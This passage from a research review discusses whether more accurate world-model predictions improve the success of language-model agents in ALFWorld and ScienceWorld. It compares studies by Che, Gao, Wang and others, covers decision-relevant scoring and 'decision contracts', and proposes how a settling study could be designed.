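| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

Training on mismatched outcomes made the model much worse at predicting, but it still tripled the success rate. Training on true outcomes raised the rate by less than three points more. When Che and colleagues removed the list of actions and the model had to write its own, the version trained on true outcomes succeeded in 9.0% of attempts, compared with 14.5% for the version trained on mismatched outcomes and 14.3% for the one trained on coin flips.

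In ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, true outcomes raised the share of correct predictions to 71.7%, compared with 10.1% for mismatched outcomes. The success rate per attempt was 1.7% with true outcomes and 1.1% with mismatched ones. Success was too rare for this difference to show much about whether prediction helps.

The trained versions weighed one action against another more often than the untrained one did. In the ALFWorld runs with a list, they spent 2% to 3% of their steps repeating themselves, compared with 25% for the untrained version. Che and colleagues suggest that training has effects like these regardless of what the model learns about the world. The changes accompanied the higher success rates, but the experiment doesn't show that the changes caused the improvement.

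This is good evidence that a gain in success after prediction training doesn't prove that better predictions caused it. It is weaker evidence that accurate predictions are useless to an agent, because the model didn't have to use its predictions when it acted.

### When better predictions did lead to better actions

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, made the agent's choice depend directly on its predictions. Their agent, also a language model playing ALFWorld, proposed four actions at each step. A world model predicted what the game would print after each one. A critic, a network trained to estimate the chance of eventually completing the task, then scored the four predicted situations, and the agent took the action with the highest score. The table shows success on 274 games:

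| How the agent chose among four actions | Success |
|---|---|
| Most frequent proposal | 56.9% |
| Critic, with predictions from an untrained world model | 61.7% |
| Critic, with predictions from a trained world model | 66.4% |
| Critic, with the true next situation | 70.4% |

Here, success rose with the quality of the predictions. It was 4.7 points higher with the trained world model than with the untrained one, a difference of about 13 games, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. But the order of the results is what we would expect if accuracy helps.

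The trained world model's predictions were exactly right 99.7% of the time when the next text followed from what the agent had already seen, but only 26% of the time when the text revealed objects the agent had not seen, such as the contents of a closed cupboard. An average over both kinds of text would be a poor measure of accuracy on either.

These mistakes seem to have had little effect on success. The world model predicted only the text and kept the old list of available actions, whereas the true next situation came with a new list. When Gao and colleagues combined the true text with the old list, success was 65.3%, about the same as with the predicted text. Removing the unseen objects from the true text, however, lowered success to 59.1%, so those objects did matter. An inexact prediction can evidently be good enough. A prediction that a fridge contains an egg and a tomato counts as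 wrong if the fridge actually contains an egg and a lettuce, but it may still lead the critic to favour opening the fridge when the task requires food.

Gao and colleagues then used these comparisons to train the agent, which afterwards acted without the world model. In one version of the method, the world model kept learning as the agent changed. In another, it stayed as it was at the start:

| | Updated world model | Fixed world model |
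|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 88.4% | 76.3% |
| ScienceWorld | 47.2% | 38.7% |

On ScienceWorld, the fixed model's predictions became less accurate as the agent reached new situations, and the critic's preferences based on them became less reliable. Each figure for the fixed model comes from a single training run, while the others are averages of three. The results are still fairly good evidence that accuracy matters when an agent relies on the predictions.

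Che and colleagues cite a study with a similar result. Gupta and colleagues trained models to predict the states of a Rubik's cube, and the models that internally represented the cube more accurately gained more from later training on the task. The position of every coloured square on a Rubik's cube can affect which move is best, so a model has little irrelevant detail to predict.

These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues. Extra training usually improves a model's predictions of both relevant and irrelevant things, so a better-trained version of the same model will tend to be more useful. Comparing different kinds of model is riskier, because one may have a lower total error only because it better predicts things that don't matter. The comparison of tile-coded and constant-feature touch predictions was between different kinds of model.

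### Who decides what matters

One could replace total error with a score that counts only the relevant errors, but the designer would then have to decide which errors are relevant, which is much of the work that automatic scoring was meant to remove.

Scoring models with a list of the numbers relevant to a task may be less work than inspection. Wang and colleagues found that, in a set of 24 noisy models, a plain list ranked the models just as well as exact weights for how much each number mattered. A designer could write such a list once for each task and use it to score any number of models.

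However, the list has to be right. Adding only the irrelevant colour weakened the rank correlation with success from −0.98 to −0.45 in the 48 noisy models. Leaving out relevant numbers did no harm, but only because those models had the same level of noise in all six. A real model might be accurate about the position of the key and wrong about the door, and a list without the door would not reveal the error.

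The right list also changes with the task. Wang and colleagues added a second task in which the colour determined which of two squares was the goal and which was a hazard. A model with noise in the colour succeeded 97% of the time on the original task but only 82% on the new one, while a model with similar noise in the flipping switch succeeded 97% of the time on both. A designer writing the list for the first task would have had no reason to include the colour.

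Wang and colleagues tried to remove this step by having a program estimate what mattered. They trained a network to estimate the value of each situation, then varied one number at a time and measured how much the estimate changed. About 40% of the resulting weight fell on irrelevant numbers, and the score based on these weights predicted success no better than total error did. In their main results, they knew which numbers were relevant because they had designed the world.

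Yu and colleagues would keep the step and make it explicit. They propose that developers publish a "decision contract" with each world model, which names the tasks, the policies, how far ahead the model has to predict, the features that matter and the intended use. They distinguish six uses, each of which calls for different evidence:

| Use | What to evaluate |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Visual quality, meaning and physical plausibility |
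| Evaluating policies | Whether the model ranks policies correctly and estimates their values well |
| Planning | Whether changing an action changes the predicted outcome correctly, over the whole task |
| Improving policies | Whether the policy search exploits the model's errors, and whether the model signals uncertainty |
| Producing training data | Whether the data improve later learning |
| Representation | Whether the model's internal description is useful for planning |

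A contract of this kind records the designer's knowledge in a form that a program can use, much like the fourth part of a prediction's specification suggested earlier for the touch case. The designer still has to supply that knowledge. Ranking policies requires the least of it, because an evaluator can run several policies in the real environment and check whether the model puts them in the same order. But this requires real outcomes, and a planner may still find a policy unlike any that were tested.

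The study by Che and colleagues also relied on people to decide in advance which errors were relevant. The games come with a program that checks whether a task is complete, so nobody had to specify which details of a situation matter for success. But the machine judge's instructions were to check whether a prediction gets the effect of the action right and to ignore wording, formatting and order.

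Gao and colleagues come closest to removing it. Their critic learned from whether attempts succeeded, without being told which objects or events were important, so a brief message that a mug is now hot could raise its estimate more than a long list of objects in a cupboard. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent has to focus on a non-living thing and then put it in a box. The agent is allowed to focus on the air, but it can't put air in a box. The critics from three training runs rated focusing on the air between 0.03 and 0.34, and going to the hallway between 0.54 and 0.80. The researchers then played both choices through to the end 24 times. Focusing on the air never led to success, while going to the hallway did 19 times.

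The critic was far less reliable when the choice was less clear. In an earlier test on ALFWorld, given the true next situations, it ranked the better of two actions first in only 57% of pairs, and in 71% of the quarter of pairs where its scores differed most. The training method therefore checks the critic against actual outcomes by returning to a random earlier step of an attempt, trying a different action and playing on to the end. If the critic's preferences haven't led to better outcomes recently, the method gives them less weight or none.

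This replaces the designer's list with two other requirements. Someone has to define success, and the system has to be able to go back and try again. Both are easy in a text game. A robot in a house can't return to the moment before it dropped a plate, and a prediction that no task uses yet has no success signal to learn from. (Kearney's meta-gradient method has the same limit.)

### What would settle the question

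Existing studies mostly show that more accurate predictions can be more useful, or that they can fail to be. To find out which is more common, researchers would have to measure the rank correlation between prediction error and task success in many domains, such as household robots, driving, software and medical decisions. They should use models trained in the ordinary way, because results from models with added noise depend on where the researchers put the noise.

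Each domain would also need more than a handful of models. With seven models, a rank correlation has to be stronger than about 0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 30, it only has to be stronger than about 0.36. The models should all use the same planner, because a bad model with a good planner can outperform a good model with a poor one.

The study should compare total error with a decision-relevant score whose weights a program finds without human help. The program should fix the weights before it receives any results from the test models, and researchers should then repeat the comparison on tasks absent from the program's data. If total error predicted success in most domains, designers could rely on it and inspect only the exceptions. If only the decision-relevant score did, automatic evaluation would still be possible, but it would depend on the method for finding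 the weights. If neither did, designers would have to keep deciding what matters in each domain, and the kind of failure that Kearney and colleagues found in a bare Minecraft room would be common.
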